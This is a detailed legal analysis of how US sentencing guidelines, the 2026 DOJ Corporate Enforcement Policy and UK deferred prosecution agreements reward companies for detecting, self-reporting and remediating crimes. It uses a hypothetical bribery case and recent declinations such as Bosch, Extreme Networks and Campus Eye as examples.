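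### Arlen's objection that the discounts are too small

Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argued that the credit is often too small to make a company look for crime or report it. By the logic of Kaplow and Shavell's model, if the government has a one-in-three chance of catching the company anyway, reporting has to cut the penalty by at least two-thirds to leave the company no worse off.

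Whether the Guidelines offer that much depends on the company's starting score. Full credit for reporting cuts the minimum fine by 95% for a company that starts at 5 and by 50% for one that starts at 10. A large company with guilty senior managers and a similar offense in the previous five years starts at 12, and its minimum fine falls by only 30%. Arlen called this pattern perverse because crimes by the managers of large companies can be the hardest for the government to detect and the most harmful.

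Even these percentages overstate the benefit of reporting, because a company that stays silent and gets caught can still cooperate and take 2 points off its score. Using the low end of each range, a company starting at 10 would pay $20 million if it reported and $32 million if it was caught and then cooperated, so it should report only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 62.5%. (Arlen's table gives a 30% cut for this company because it subtracts 3 points from 10 instead of comparing a score of 8 with one of 5.) A company starting at 5 would pay $1 million if it reported and $12 million if it was caught and then cooperated, so it should report if it thinks the chance is above about 8%.

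However, the Guidelines reduce only the fine. Suppose each company also owes $20 million in restitution if the crime comes to light. The company starting at 5 would then owe $21 million if it reports and $32 million if it is caught without reporting, so reporting pays only if the chance of being caught exceeds 66%. For the company starting at 10, the chance has to exceed 77%. Arlen thought the government catches far fewer than a third of financial crimes on its own.

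She also objected to the requirement that a company accept responsibility to earn the 5 points. A company can't be confident that a judge will agree it has done so unless it pleads guilty, which discourages companies from reporting suspicious conduct that they think may have been legal.

Her argument about programs is similar. Suppose a large company expects its managers to commit one crime, which the government has a 50% chance of discovering. A program would raise that chance to 100%. Without the program, the company has a 50% chance of paying a fine of $40 million to $80 million, so its expected fine is $20 million to $40 million. With the program, it gets 3 points of credit but is certain to pay $28 million to $56 million, so it is better off without the program.

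That example understates how much a company could reduce its fine. The company already has to report promptly to get the program credit, and if it also cooperates and accepts responsibility, its fine drops to between $8 million and $16 million, well below what it would expect to pay without a program. Arlen acknowledged in a footnote that reporting is worth more to a company with an effective program. But the company would have to trust that a judge would find its program effective even though its own managers broke the law. The $20 million in restitution also offsets most of the savings. Using the low end of each range again, the company would pay $28 million with the program, while without it the company would expect to pay $30 million, or $26 million if it planned to cooperate once caught.

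Arlen's case is therefore strongest for large companies that can't rely on the 2010 exception, and for any company that would owe a lot besides the fine. For a company starting at 5, she argues instead that if it expects to learn of crimes before the government does, it can get nearly the whole discount by reporting whatever it happens to hear about. It then has little reason to pay for a program that would find more.

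### Why so few convicted companies get the credit

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a review for the Commission, covers sentencing in fiscal years 1992 to 2021. Courts sentenced 4,946 organizations in that period, and only 11 received credit for an effective compliance program. Nearly 90% had no program, and 1.5% received the 5-point reduction for reporting their offenses.

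The figures were much the same in fiscal 2025. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* covers 36 of the 110 organizations sentenced, those for which the court is known to have applied the fine guideline. One of the 36 had an effective program, and none had reported its own offense. Fifteen cooperated with the investigation, 14 only accepted responsibility, and 7 did neither.

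These figures include only companies that prosecutors charged and convicted. They exclude companies whose programs prevented a crime, and companies that found a crime, reported it and received a declination or an NPA. The figures therefore don't show that compliance programs are worthless, or that hardly any company has a good one.

Suppose an employee has committed a crime at each of 1,000 companies, and half of the companies have good compliance programs. If prosecutors convict 1% of the companies with good programs and 20% of the others, courts will sentence 5 of the first group and 100 of the second. Fewer than 5% of the sentenced companies will have had a good program, even though half of all the companies did. That percentage would be the same whether the programs were excellent at exposing crime or prosecutors were simply impressed by them.

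For the same reason, the figures can't show that programs work. Grilli and colleagues suggested that lacking an effective program may contribute to prosecutions. That may be true, but 70% of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small companies might be less likely to have a formal program whether or not they break the law. About a quarter of the 4,946 were also environmental cases outside the formula, so they couldn't have received the credit. The records may be incomplete too. Arlen cited research by Brandon Garrett, a law professor, who found that the Commission's data left out many convicted companies and that some convicted companies appeared to have reported themselves.

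### The same standards in the prosecutor's office

The best reply to Arlen is that most of the reward no longer comes from the fine formula. Grilli and colleagues wrote that the Guidelines' most significant achievement was the widespread acceptance of their criteria for an effective program, which companies and prosecutors use in cases that never reach a sentencing judge. Arlen largely agreed that the reward had moved to charging decisions. In 1999 Eric Holder, then Deputy Attorney General, told prosecutors to weigh self-policing when deciding whether to charge a company, and a decision not to charge is worth far more than anything a judge can offer under Chapter Eight.

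She thought the formula still mattered. Prosecutors still charge some companies that report themselves, and a company that expects a conviction has to plan around the Guidelines. The formula also affects negotiated outcomes. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that the March 2026 policy offers some companies 50% to 75% off the low end of the Guidelines range, so a higher score still means a larger fine.

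Prosecutors assess compliance programs using the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which does not assign points. They judge each program individually, taking account of the company's size, industry, locations and regulators. Their three main questions are whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority for it to function, and whether it works in practice.

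This lets prosecutors reward things that the formula doesn't count. A judge can give the 3 points only for a program that was in place at the time of the offense. If Harrow builds a proper program after finding the bribe, it gets none of them, but prosecutors can still count the new program in its favor. Because prosecutors have this flexibility, Harrow's board can't calculate in advance what a bigger audit budget would be worth. Arlen also pointed out that many DPAs and NPAs require the company to set up a compliance program, which suggests that prosecutors often grant leniency to companies that didn't have a good one. If so, much of the reward goes to cooperation after the fact, and a company could earn it without having looked for offenses.

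The September 2024 version added questions about artificial intelligence, and Covington's *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) quotes several of them. Prosecutors ask how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to comply with criminal law, and whether it manages AI risks as part of its wider risk management. If the company uses AI in its business or compliance program, they ask what controls ensure that the AI is trustworthy, reliable and used in line with the law and the company's code of conduct. According to NAVEX's *Criminal Division’s Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, Nicole Argentieri, then a senior Justice Department official, said that prosecutors would also examine whether a company tests whether its technology works as intended. If Harrow used an AI tool to screen its consultants, prosecutors could ask whether anyone had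 checked how many fake consultants it let through.

On December 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced guidance specifically for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence." Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) explains that this is the department's term for advanced AI. The department's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026) presents the guidance as part of an effort to investigate and prosecute misconduct involving such systems. Prosecutors could therefore examine an AI developer's testing and monitoring after a suspected crime.

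## Declination under the Justice Department's enforcement policy

If Harrow reports its bribe to federal prosecutors, its case may never reach sentencing. On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department (DOJ) issued its Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy (CEP), under which it promises not to charge a company that reports its own crime and meets three other conditions. The policy applies to every federal corporate criminal case except antitrust cases. It replaced differing policies across the department's divisions and its 93 US Attorneys' Offices, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

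### The three parts

Under Part I, a company can receive a declination if it voluntarily discloses the misconduct, cooperates fully with the investigation, and remediates in good time, which means fixing both what went wrong and its causes, and if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains from the misconduct and compensate any victims.

Part II covers near misses, in which the company cooperated and remediated fully, but either its good-faith report didn't count as voluntary (perhaps because prosecutors already knew about the crime) or aggravating circumstances call for a criminal resolution. Prosecutors then offer an NPA of less than three years, with no monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the Guidelines range. They can insist on a harsher resolution if the aggravating circumstances are particularly egregious or there are several of them.

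Part III covers all other companies, including those that stay silent until prosecutors catch them. Prosecutors choose the form of the resolution, its length, the penalty and whether to impose a monitor, but they can take no more than 50% off the fine. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* (2026) notes a presumption that the discount comes off the low end of the fine range if the company fully cooperated and remediated. For other companies, it may come off a higher figure.

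### Cooperation and remediation

Most of the definitions come from the version the Criminal Division adopted in May 2025, DOJ's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. A company cooperates fully when it volunteers all the relevant facts it knows, apart from legally privileged ones. Harrow would have to name everyone involved in the bribe, however senior, and identify the source of each fact. It would also have to preserve and produce its records, including those held abroad, and make employees available for interviews. If prosecutors wanted to question the sales manager first, Harrow would have to postpone its own interview with him.

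Every company starts with no cooperation credit and has to earn it. Under the 2026 version of the policy, prosecutors must consider a company's size, sophistication and finances, so they shouldn't expect a small manufacturer to cooperate on the scale of a multinational.

Harrow wouldn't have to conduct its own investigation of the bribe. The 2025 text treats an internal investigation as optional and encourages companies to report before finishing one. This makes disclosure cheaper. It also means a company can earn a declination as easily for a crime it found by accident as for one its auditors spent years looking for.

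Remediation standards stayed the same in 2026, according to Paul, Weiss. The company must analyze and address the root causes of the misconduct, set up an effective compliance program, and discipline the culprits and their supervisors. It must also keep proper business records, which includes controlling employees' use of disappearing messages. Harrow would need to work out why one manager could hire and pay a consultant without anyone checking.

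### Aggravating circumstances

The policy lists four kinds of aggravating circumstance:

- the nature and seriousness of the offense
- how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company
- how much harm it caused
- the company's criminal record.

Only the last has anything close to a definition. A single bribe by a regional manager probably isn't widespread misconduct, but Harrow would have a weaker case for declination if the auditor found fake consultants in five other regions.

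The 2026 policy treats repeat offenders more strictly than the 2025 version. In 2025, an earlier criminal case counted only if it was both less than five years old and based on similar misconduct. Now it counts if either is true. If Harrow had pleaded guilty to customs fraud three years ago, the plea would count against it now but wouldn't have in 2025. The same goes for a foreign bribery case from 2010, but a customs fraud conviction from that year still wouldn't count.

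Even with aggravating circumstances, prosecutors may recommend a declination if they think the company's disclosure, cooperation and remediation outweigh them.

### From a bribery pilot to a department-wide policy

Before 2016, a company that confessed to bribing foreign officials could hope for leniency but had no formal policy to rely on. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces the change to a pilot program that the Justice Department's Criminal Division launched in April 2016 for violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against foreign bribery. The division made the program permanent in 2017. It extended the policy beyond bribery in 2018, according to the department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement*, and rewrote it in January 2023 to cover all of its corporate cases.

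| Version | Company that meets every condition | Company that reports but misses a declination | Company that doesn't report but later cooperates fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Eligible for a declination | Up to 50% off | Up to 25% off |
| January 2023 | Presumption of a declination | 50% to 75% off | Up to 50% off |
| May 2025 | Prosecutors "will decline" | 75% off, generally with an NPA | Up to 50% off |
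| March 2026 | Prosecutors "will decline," across the department | 50% to 75% off, generally with an NPA | Up to 50% off |

Since 2016, the Justice Department has improved its offer both to companies that report their offenses and to those that don't. Andrews and colleagues observe that some companies still choose silence, partly because they can get a discount even if prosecutors catch them. But in foreign bribery settlements under the 2023 policy, no company that failed to make a timely, voluntary disclosure received the full 50% discount. The aviation company AAR and the chemicals company Albemarle came close, with 45% each.

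The May 2025 revision also removed a reward for detection. Under DOJ's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2023), a company with aggravating circumstances could still get a declination if it reported immediately, cooperated and remediated to an extraordinary degree, and had an effective compliance program that had enabled it to identify the misconduct. The 2025 version replaced these conditions with a general weighing of the circumstances, so a company no longer needs to show that its own program found the misconduct, although the change probably made disclosure more attractive because companies had complained that "immediate" and "extraordinary" were unclear.

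The same revision dropped executives' involvement and large profits from the list of aggravating circumstances. Prosecutors can presumably still consider both when they judge how serious an offense was.

### What each part would cost Harrow

Suppose Harrow stays silent, prosecutors catch it, and it then cooperates. Its culpability score falls from 7 to 5, which gives a fine range of $20 million to $40 million. Harrow must also forfeit its $4 million profit. The table applies each part of the policy to that range.

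| Outcome | Fine | Forfeiture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I: declination | None | $4m | $4m |
| Part II: 75% off | $5m | $4m | $9m |
| Part II: 50% off | $10m | $4m | $14m |
| Part III: 50% off the low end | $10m | $4m | $14m |
| Part III: 25% off the low end | $15m | $4m | $19m |
| Part III: no discount | $20m to $40m | $4m | $24m to $44m |

Under the 2025 version, a company with a near miss always paid $5 million less than the lowest fine available to a company that did not disclose. In the 2026 version, the smallest discount in Part II equals the largest in Part III, so disclosure no longer guarantees a lower fine in a near miss. A company in Part II can still generally count on an NPA and no monitor.

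If Harrow is sure of a declination and would get the full 50% off if caught, reporting saves money once the chance of discovery exceeds 29% ($4 million divided by $14 million). If it expects a near miss with 75% off, the chance has to exceed 64%. If reporting would earn only 50% off, it saves no money even if discovery is certain.

These figures often overstate the cost of a near miss because they apply the same range to every outcome. If Harrow reported in time but the harm was too severe for a declination, the Guidelines' reporting credit would lower the low end of its range to $8 million. Part II would then reduce the fine to between $2 million and $4 million, for a total of $6 million to $8 million. A company that reported too late might not get the Guidelines credit, so its costs would be closer to those in the table.

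Even the prospect of a declination may not make it worthwhile for a company to look for a crime. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the bribe if Harrow never looks, and a 30% chance once its auditor has written a report. The expected cost is $1.4 million if Harrow doesn't look and $4.2 million if it finds the bribe and conceals it. A declination costs $4 million. Harrow would therefore report a bribe it had already found, but it would have been better off not looking, even without counting the auditor's and lawyers' fees.

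### How firm the promise is

"Will decline" is a stronger promise than a presumption, but prosecutors still decide whether a company has met the conditions. They judge whether it held anything back, whether its new compliance program is good enough and whether its offense was too serious. The head of the relevant division or the local US Attorney must also approve the outcome, in coordination with the Deputy Attorney General's office. Harrow would have to confess before it knew how these officials would decide, and it couldn't take the confession back.

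The 2026 policy reduces the uncertainty a little. Under it, prosecutors should try to gather the facts they need to decide whether a company is eligible, and tell the company as soon as practicable. When they sign an agreement, they must include enough information to explain how much cooperation credit the company received, which lets lawyers compare cases.

A company that thought prosecutors had broken the promise almost certainly couldn't enforce the policy in court. The 2025 version was part of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, which by its own terms creates no enforceable rights. *Fokker* supports this conclusion, because the appeals court treated the choice of whom to charge as a decision for the executive branch. An NPA gives a company more protection because it is a contract, but prosecutors don't sign one until long after the company has confessed.

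The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which handles many Wall Street cases, briefly offered a way around this problem. On February 24, 2026, it announced a program for companies that reported fraud and other willful violations of securities and commodities laws. An eligible company could get a conditional declination letter within two to three weeks of coming forward. The CEP appeared to supersede the program two weeks later. Cleary Gottlieb thought it was unclear whether the New York office could keep issuing such letters under the new policy. Without an early letter, a company may cooperate for months or years before it has anything in writing.

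The policy could also change while a company waits. The networking company Extreme Networks reported sanctions violations in October 2022 and signed an NPA in October 2026, under a policy that didn't exist when it came forward. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) points out that the agreement lasts three years, although Part II calls for fewer than three. Matthew Galeotti, who led the Criminal Division when it issued the 2025 version, expects the current policy to last "for some time," according to Foley's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, but companies that report now depend on future officials to keep it.

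The lawyer Sean Tonolli reviewed the 2025 corporate cases of the Criminal Division's Fraud Section and found that none of the resolutions included a monitor. The section used every type of resolution, from declinations to guilty pleas. It also indicted three companies, which it hadn't done in 15 years.

### The first declinations

The first declination under the CEP went to Balt, a foreign medical device company, over bribes between 2017 and 2023 that earned it more than $1.2 million. Haynes Boone's *DOJ New Business-Friendly Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) dates the declination letter to March 17, 2026. The policy was then a week old, so it can't have persuaded Balt to come forward. Bosch received a declination in June.

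The third declination went to Campus Eye Management, which provided billing and other services to an optometry practice and an eye-surgery center. Prosecutors allege that the founder of both businesses billed Medicare for unnecessary eye tests from at least 2015 and paid doctors for referrals, disguising the payments as consulting fees. He and outside investors formed Campus Eye in December 2021, and he became its chief executive. The company dismissed him in March 2023, and at some point it discovered the alleged schemes and reported them. On July 29, 2026, prosecutors announced that they had declined to charge the company and that a grand jury had indicted the founder, according to DOJ's *Fraud Division Resolves Fraud Investigation of Eye Care Group*.

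According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), Medicare and other insurers had paid Campus Eye about $3.7 million for the tests, but prosecutors concluded that a payment above $1 million would "substantially threaten" the company's survival. They accepted $1 million, to go to the victims. For a company in financial trouble, a declination can therefore cost less than the proceeds of the crime.

The case also shows that a chief executive's alleged involvement needn't rule out a declination. Under the 2023 policy, that involvement could have deprived Campus Eye of the presumption in its favor. But the founder had allegedly started the scheme years before the company existed, and had used the Medicare income to attract its investors. Sidley's *DOJ Grants First Healthcare Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) infers that those investors uncovered the fraud and reported it. Prosecutors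 may have been more sympathetic to them than to a company whose longtime managers had planned a crime together. The declination letter doesn't settle this, because it cites the absence of aggravating circumstances without explaining why there were none.

### The Fraud Division's charging memo

The Justice Department created the National Fraud Enforcement Division, which handled the Campus Eye case, in April 2026. On October 1, the division released a memo on corporate investigations and charging. Its prosecutors should follow the department's wider corporate enforcement policies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026) reports that the division's Corporate Enforcement Section will check that companies keep to their criminal resolutions.

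But under the memo, prosecutors also "must place great weight" on a new list of factors when they consider charges. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that these include whether a case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses. A company that meets every condition of Part I should still get a declination. The new factors could matter more when prosecutors decide whether an offense is too serious for Part I, or choose an outcome under Part III. Campus Eye's case involved Medicare, a government program, but prosecutors resolved it two months before the memo.

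The division may also make it riskier for companies to stay silent. Experts quoted in Law360's *New Fraud Division Flexes Might In Latest Enforcement Policy* said that the division plans to use data analysis to pursue certain types of fraud quickly. If prosecutors can spot suspicious billing without a tip from the company, more companies will face a chance of discovery high enough to make reporting worthwhile. The analysis would probably do less to expose a bribe like Harrow's, which passed through a consultant abroad and was most visible in the company's own invoices.

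## When a disclosure counts as voluntary

Harrow can count on a declination only if its report to prosecutors qualifies as a voluntary self-disclosure. The law firm Davis Polk lists the CEP's six conditions:

1. The company reports in good faith.
2. It reports to the appropriate part of the Justice Department.
3. The Department doesn't already know about the misconduct.
4. The company had no earlier obligation to disclose it to the Department.
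5. It reports before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or of a government investigation.
6. It reports reasonably promptly after learning of the misconduct.

The Department in effect gives credit in exchange for information, and it doesn't want to give credit for facts that it already has, that the company must disclose anyway, or that it would soon have learned. The Department usually treats a disclosure of such facts as a "near miss", according to McDermott's *DOJ further incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy*.

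### Good faith

This condition should stop companies from earning credit with a partial confession. Harrow might be tempted to report the $300,000 payment as a bookkeeping error and leave out the official who received it. McCullough, Moss and Moore (2026) warn in *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity* that a company won't get credit if it artificially limits its investigation or ignores signs of a crime, and then makes a narrower disclosure to a regulator.

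Good faith is harder to judge when a company's account turns out to be wrong. After its equipment reached a Russian missile maker, Extreme Networks told investors that the sale had gone through a Russian distributor. CRN's *Extreme Networks Says IT Gear Sold To Russian Weapons Maker By Distributor* quotes the company's claim that a former employee had "perpetuated this scheme" by going to work for the distributor. The Treasury later concluded that Extreme's Russian subsidiary had entered a false customer name in the company's database, and that US compliance staff had missed many warning signs. If a company gives prosecutors a similarly incomplete account, they have to work out whether the company was mistaken or withholding information.

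### The right recipient

A company can't choose to report to whichever prosecutors it expects to be most lenient. On March 30, 2026, the Justice Department's National Security Division announced that companies should report any violations of export control, sanctions and other national security laws to it. Companies used to report sanctions problems to the Treasury and export problems to the Commerce Department. If the violation may be criminal, they should now also report it to the division, as Mukhi explains in *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026). According to Paul Hastings, the division has a dedicated email inbox for these reports.

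Some crimes fall under more than one office. If Harrow's bribe had won a contract in a country under US sanctions, both the fraud prosecutors and the National Security Division might want the case. Harrow shouldn't lose its credit for reporting to the wrong office, because a good-faith report to one part of the Department still qualifies if another part takes over the case, according to JD Supra's *One Policy For All*.

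Reporting to a different agency is a much more serious mistake. Disclosures to federal regulators, state and local governments, and civil enforcement agencies "generally do not qualify" under the 2026 policy, which McCullough and colleagues note makes explicit what the 2025 version only implied. A regulator might settle the matter as a civil violation and never tell prosecutors, who would then get nothing in exchange for their leniency. The rule would also apply to an AI developer that reports a safety incident to a state agency, as some state laws now require.

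As an exception, a good-faith disclosure to a regulator or civil agency "may qualify if appropriate under the circumstances." This probably suits a company that had no reason to suspect a crime when it reported. Suppose Harrow tells the Commerce Department that it shipped some pumps without a license because a clerk misread the rules. Two months later it finds emails showing that a salesman knew about the license requirement and ignored it. Harrow has a good claim to the exception if it takes the emails to prosecutors straight away, but it would have almost no claim if it had already had them when it wrote to Commerce and left them out.

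According to the Justice Department, an earlier policy of its Tax Division set a deadline for companies that had already gone to the Internal Revenue Service or another appropriate regulator. They could still get credit if they told the division within 15 days, or later with good cause. The CEP's exception, as McCullough and colleagues quote it, has no deadline, so a company relying on it can't be sure how long it has.

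### A duty to tell someone else

Prosecutors don't want to reward a company for doing what it already had to do. The policy that US Attorneys' Offices used before the current one, the CEP, was stricter on this point. As the Justice Department explained at the time, a company lost credit if it had any existing obligation to disclose, for example under a regulation, a contract or an earlier settlement. Under the CEP, an existing obligation rules out credit only if it was a duty to disclose to the Justice Department itself.

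Suppose Harrow also sells pumps to a US agency, under a contract that requires it to tell the agency's inspector general about any suspected bribery. Unlike the old rule, the CEP wouldn't deny Harrow credit because of that duty. But the inspector general may call a prosecutor as soon as Harrow's letter arrives. Harrow could then fail the condition that the Department not already know about the bribe, or the condition that no investigation be imminent, because it had honored its contract. Harrow would be safest reporting to the inspector general and the Department on the same day. A duty to inform investors is riskier still, because telling them makes the news public at once.

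The condition affects companies that have already settled a case the most. Extreme's NPA requires it to keep reporting to the Department for three years. If it finds another violation that the agreement requires it to report, that report won't count as voluntary. Extreme would still have a strong reason to disclose the violation, since silence could breach the agreement, but it couldn't expect the usual reward.

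### What prosecutors know or are about to learn

Without the conditions on prior knowledge and imminent exposure, a company could wait until it was about to be caught and then confess for a lighter penalty. But companies often can't tell how much prosecutors know. If a former employee has already written to the Department, Harrow's report may count only as a near miss, even if Harrow believes it is the first to come forward. The policy reduces this risk by allowing a company that receives a whistleblower's report to still qualify if it discloses within 120 days.

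A 2025 case tested what counts as an imminent investigation. An employee of the Universities Space Research Association (USRA), a nonprofit that works with NASA, had sold software licenses to a Chinese university subject to US export restrictions. After NASA began asking about license sales, USRA investigated, the employee confessed, and USRA reported him to the Justice Department's National Security Division, according to Legal Newsline. Prosecutors may not have known about the sales, since NASA isn't part of the Justice Department, but USRA had investigated only because a federal agency was asking questions. Prosecutors still treated its report as a voluntary self-disclosure and declined to charge USRA. The Justice Department noted that the division's policy at the time generally promised only a non-prosecution agreement, so this was more lenient than the policy required.

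USRA's case suggests that a disclosure can still count as voluntary even if another agency has asked questions. But prosecutors decided the case under a policy that the CEP has since replaced, and they may be less lenient when the agency asking questions has its own investigators.

### Bosch and Extreme Networks

Two export cases from 2026 show how much can depend on timing. In one, the Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch over sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, a decision that Mayer Brown's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination* (2026) dates to June 17. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries sold Huawei more than $70 million worth of sensors and software without a license. The products were made outside the United States, but US rules cover some foreign goods made with American technology. The Justice Department's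 *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes Bosch's compliance staff as "ill-equipped" to give accurate guidance on those rules. Bosch reported the sales before it had finished investigating them, and prosecutors accepted the report as timely, according to Morrison Foerster.

Extreme's employees in Russia sold networking equipment to MMZ Avangard, which makes anti-aircraft missiles and belongs to a sanctioned state company. They hid the buyer by naming another Russian firm as the customer. An internal whistleblower reported some of this in April 2022, and Extreme investigated with outside lawyers. Several months later it received more allegations, and it reopened and widened the investigation. The wider investigation was still going in October, when a journalist contacted the company with information suggesting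 that its Russian employees had broken the law deliberately. Extreme disclosed the matter to the National Security Division a few days before the journalist's article appeared.

The article was probably Reuters' *How a US firm supplied networking technology*, which drew on sales records and on emails between Extreme's employees, customers and distributors. Prosecutors decided that Extreme had reported because it was about to be exposed, so it didn't qualify for a declination. But they gave significant weight to its earlier attempts to investigate incomplete allegations, and in October 2026 they signed the first near-miss NPA under the CEP.

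| | Bosch | Extreme Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sales involved | More than $70 million | Less than $500,000 |
| Internal investigation at disclosure | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Outcome | Declination | Three-year NPA |
| Criminal fine | None | $487,861 |
| Profits or forfeiture | $11,430,098 | $487,861 |
| Regulator's penalty | $36,184,680 (Commerce) | $1,529,685 (Treasury) |
| Overlap | Part of the profits counts toward the Commerce penalty | The criminal fine counts toward the Treasury penalty |
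| Total after overlap | Between $36.2 million and $47.6 million | About $2.02 million |

In both cases the company paid the regulator more than it paid prosecutors. Extreme's Treasury penalty was larger than its criminal fine and forfeiture combined, which came to about $976,000. Extreme still owed the Treasury $1,041,824 even after the overlap was subtracted, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026).

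The overlap also means that Extreme may have lost little or no money by not getting a declination. If prosecutors had declined the case and taken the same $487,861 in proceeds, the Treasury would presumably have collected its full $1,529,685, and the total would again have been $2.02 million. Extreme might have paid somewhat less if, like Bosch, it had given up only its profits, because it forfeited nearly all the revenue from the sales. The clearer loss is having to meet the NPA's compliance, reporting and certification terms for three years.

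The Treasury judged the same disclosure differently. It classed Extreme's case as egregious but voluntarily self-disclosed, so the penalty started at half the legal maximum of about $3.4 million. The Treasury then took off another 10%. A company can therefore get credit from a regulator for a report that prosecutors consider too late.

The two companies' conduct also differed. Bosch's staff apparently misunderstood a complicated rule, whereas some of Extreme's deliberately hid a customer that made missiles. Prosecutors might have hesitated to decline Extreme's case even if the company had reported in April. But they gave the timing as their reason, and they counted the small number of employees involved and the modest sales in Extreme's favor.

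### How soon is prompt?

The promptness condition should keep a company from waiting to see whether anyone notices a crime while the harm continues and evidence disappears. According to the Justice Department, the May 2025 version of the policy puts the burden on the company to show that it reported in time. Legal Dive paraphrases a Department official as saying that disclosure has to come shortly after the company suspects misconduct. Harrow should therefore keep a dated record of what its auditor found, who saw it and what they did next.

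Published decisions give companies little guidance on how quickly they must disclose. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, looked at nine cases in which companies received credit for timely disclosure and found a measurable period in only two. One company reported within three months of identifying possible misconduct, and within hours of confirming it. In the other case, the board told the government within two weeks of learning of the problem. In the rest, prosecutors used words such as "promptly," and none of the decision letters defined when the period for timely disclosure began.

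The clearest failure is Albemarle, the chemicals company that later got 45% off its fine. It reported bribes in Vietnam, Indonesia and India 16 months after discovering them, and prosecutors decided that this wasn't reasonably prompt, according to JD Supra. Three months can be fast enough, but Extreme's case doesn't settle whether six months is. Extreme took about six months from the first internal report, but prosecutors objected to the imminent article.

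### Investigating before reporting

A company has to investigate before it knows whether it has anything to report, but the longer it investigates, the more likely it is that someone else will report first. Extreme could have gone to prosecutors in April 2022, six months before the journalist called, but at that point it had only incomplete allegations about some of the sales.

Suppose Harrow thinks there is a 60% chance that its sales manager bribed an official and a 40% chance that he stole the money. If Harrow reports immediately and he turns out to have stolen the money, the company will have spent $1 million on lawyers and document requests to report a crime it didn't commit. The expected cost of reporting too early is 40% of $1 million, or $400,000.

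Three more months of investigation would settle the question. But if it was a bribe and somebody exposes it in the meantime, Harrow gets a near miss costing $9 million instead of a declination costing $4 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost of waiting is 60% × 5% × $5 million, or $150,000, so Harrow should investigate first. With a 20% chance it is $600,000, and Harrow should report now. Waiting and reporting now have the same expected cost when the chance of exposure is about 13%.

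No board can estimate that chance so precisely. In the summer of 2022, Extreme presumably didn't know that a reporter would soon have its emails. The Department says companies should report early and finish investigating afterwards, as Bosch did. That makes sense for a company that is already fairly sure it has broken the law, but is less attractive to one that might be innocent.

The promptness rule also treats a company that looks for crime differently from one that doesn't. Promptness is measured from when a company becomes aware of misconduct, which for Harrow may have been when its auditor sampled the invoices. If Harrow had never sampled them, it could have found the bribe by chance five years later and still reported it promptly. In the Bosch case, other companies had pointed out that the export rules might apply to its products or equipment, and Bosch missed several of these chances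 to stop the sales. Prosecutors still accepted that it had disclosed promptly, so they evidently didn't measure from when Bosch first could have found out.

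## Deferred prosecution agreements in the United Kingdom

In England and Wales, a company that reports its own crime can usually hope for a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) at best, unless prosecutors drop the matter. Under a DPA, prosecutors still charge the company, a judge has to approve the deal, and the company pays roughly what a court would have fined it after a guilty plea. In return, the company avoids a conviction. British prosecutors have no equivalent of the American declination, which needs no court approval.

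### What the statute requires

DPAs have been available since February 2014 under Schedule 17 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*. Two officials can sign them: the Director of Public Prosecutions, who runs the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), and the Director of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes serious fraud and bribery. The government can extend the power to other prosecutors. The SFO had signed 14 DPAs by May 2026, according to HSF Kramer. The CPS has used them less, but in 2023 it concluded the second largest ever, worth £615 million (Brown and Smart, *The new enforcement playbook?*, 2026).

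Only organizations can get a DPA, and only for the offenses that the schedule lists. These include fraud, bribery, theft, money laundering, tax evasion, sanctions violations and the "failure to prevent" offenses. The list has no environmental or workplace safety crimes, and ministers can add only financial or economic crimes to it. A company that discovered its own illegal emissions, as the brewer Coors did, couldn't get a DPA for them.

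The Director of Public Prosecutions and Serious Fraud Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements Code of Practice* (2014) sets two tests for prosecutors. The first requires either enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, or a reasonable suspicion based on some admissible evidence, with good grounds to think that more investigation would soon supply the remaining evidence needed. The reasonable suspicion option lets prosecutors settle a case before they could win it at trial.

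The other test is whether a DPA would serve the public interest better than a prosecution. Under the Code, prosecutors should usually prosecute unless the reasons against it clearly outweigh the reasons for it. Reasons for prosecuting include a history of similar conduct, bribery as an established business practice, and failure to report the offense within a reasonable time. Reasons against prosecuting include early reporting and cooperation, a compliance program that failed on this occasion, a complete change of management, and harm that a conviction would do to employees or the public.

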